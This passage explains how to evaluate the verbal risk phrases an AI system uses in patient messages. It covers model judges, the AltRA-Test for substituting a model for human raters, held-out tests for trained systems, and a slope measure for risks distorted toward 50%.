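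The prompt also affects accuracy. In Tao and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5's typical error rose from about 14 points to 17 when they replaced their simple prompt with a longer one from earlier research.

Some of the judge model's errors could favour the system under test. Language models tend to take ordinary phrases to mean higher probabilities than people do, so a judge may accept "unlikely" for a 24% risk although patients read the word as 18%. A judge from the same model family as the system is especially likely to interpret phrases as the system does. If the judge sees the patient's notes, its own estimate of the disease's probability may also affect how it interprets the phrase.

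Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, offer a way to decide whether a particular model may replace a human rater. An earlier method, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), requires the same people to rate every item, which would be impractical for a panel whose members each read 27 of 216 messages. The new test needs only at least three human ratings per item and works as follows:

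1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and a few human ratings for each.
2. Measure how well the ratings agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
3. Replace one human rating per item with the model's and measure the agreement again.
4. Repeat many times. The model passes if agreement falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the samples.

By default, disagreement may grow by a tenth. If people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the margin is 0.04 and agreement may fall to 0.56.

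Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for a reliable result, so the 216 messages would probably suffice. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a hospital can't assume that a judge that passed elsewhere will also pass when tested on the hospital's own messages.

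A model judge can also pass this test and still be a poor substitute for the panel. Suppose half of the readers take "unlikely" to mean 5% and the other half 25%. A judge that answers 15% has a squared difference of 100 from every reader, while two readers picked at random have an average squared difference of 200, so the judge agrees with the readers better than they agree with one another. But its answer would imply that "unlikely" conveyed a 15% score exactly and that no reader would put the risk above the 20% threshold, when half of them would.

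Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't sufficient when researchers want to capture different perspectives, and suggest running it separately for each group of readers. Separate tests would help if, say, older and younger patients read a phrase differently, but not if readers within each group disagree.

Asking a model repeatedly doesn't reproduce the disagreement either. In the 2024 study, models' answers clustered on fewer values than people's. Random sampling made most models' answers more varied, but GPT-4's stayed just as concentrated.

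A model judge is therefore useful for frequent checks between panels, such as whether a software update has changed the wording. The developer should choose a judge from a different model family, show it only the message, and adjust the overall level of its estimates to match the latest panel results. The panel is still needed to measure how much readers' beliefs vary and how many wrong decisions they make.

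A judge can also screen individual messages. Yoon and colleagues used one to infer which label an explanation supported. A judge that inferred a probability instead could flag messages where that probability is far from the score, and a person could review those before they go out.

### Extra checks for a trained system

A trained model may have memorised its examples, so testers need cases that were not in its training data. Developers can hold out three kinds of material for testing.

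- **Phrases.** If the model learned to follow a table in the prompt, the test should include a table with unfamiliar phrases and different cut-offs. A model that keeps writing "unlikely" when the new table says "improbable" has learned the old table by heart.
- **Topics.** Training might cover heart disease and infections, and the test might add cancer and side effects.
- **Score ranges.** The developer could leave out every score from 20% to 30%, then check that the wording for 25% falls between the wordings for 15% and 35%. Risks below 1% need their own examples in training as well as in the test, because a model has little basis for guessing how to describe them.

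The test should also present the same number in different forms, such as 15%, 0.15 and "15 in 100", since a model may handle only the form used in its training data.

Published results on new topics are somewhat encouraging, though these tests all used factual questions. Eikema and colleagues' trained models kept most of their gains on two other sets of questions, although the researchers note that these weren't strictly a new domain. Yeh and colleagues' best version still reduced calibration error by 30% to 62% when they applied a correction learned on one set of questions to another.

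Training can also teach a model to make risks sound closer to 50% than they are. Suppose a trained system pulls every risk halfway towards 50%, so that readers interpret a score of 5% as 27.5% and a score of 95% as 72.5%. On the ten evenly spaced scores, its average signed error is zero, its wording is consistent, and it never puts two risks in the wrong order. But it puts the patients with risks of 5% and 15% above the treatment threshold.

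The slope of readers' beliefs against the scores reveals the fault. With qᵢ for the average belief at score pᵢ, and p̄ and q̄ for the overall averages,

slope = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(qᵢ − q̄) / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)².

A slope of 1 means beliefs rise as fast as the scores. This system has a slope of 0.5, and the constant system has a slope of 0. A slope above 1 would mean the model exaggerates. The tester should calculate the slope separately for low and high scores, because a model may play down high risks and describe low ones correctly.

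The vocabulary penalty counts how many phrases the model uses. This is a cruder check, because a model that reports screening results may never need "virtually certain". It is fairer to check whether the model uses a strong phrase in cases that call for one, such as a score of 98%.

These cases need many human ratings. Of the 1,622 answers in Tao and colleagues' test set, 988 expressed moderate confidence, 64 high confidence and only 11 complete uncertainty. The small model they trained on separate ratings had a low average error on this set, but that is weak evidence of how well it would rate the strongest words, which a cautious system is most likely to avoid.
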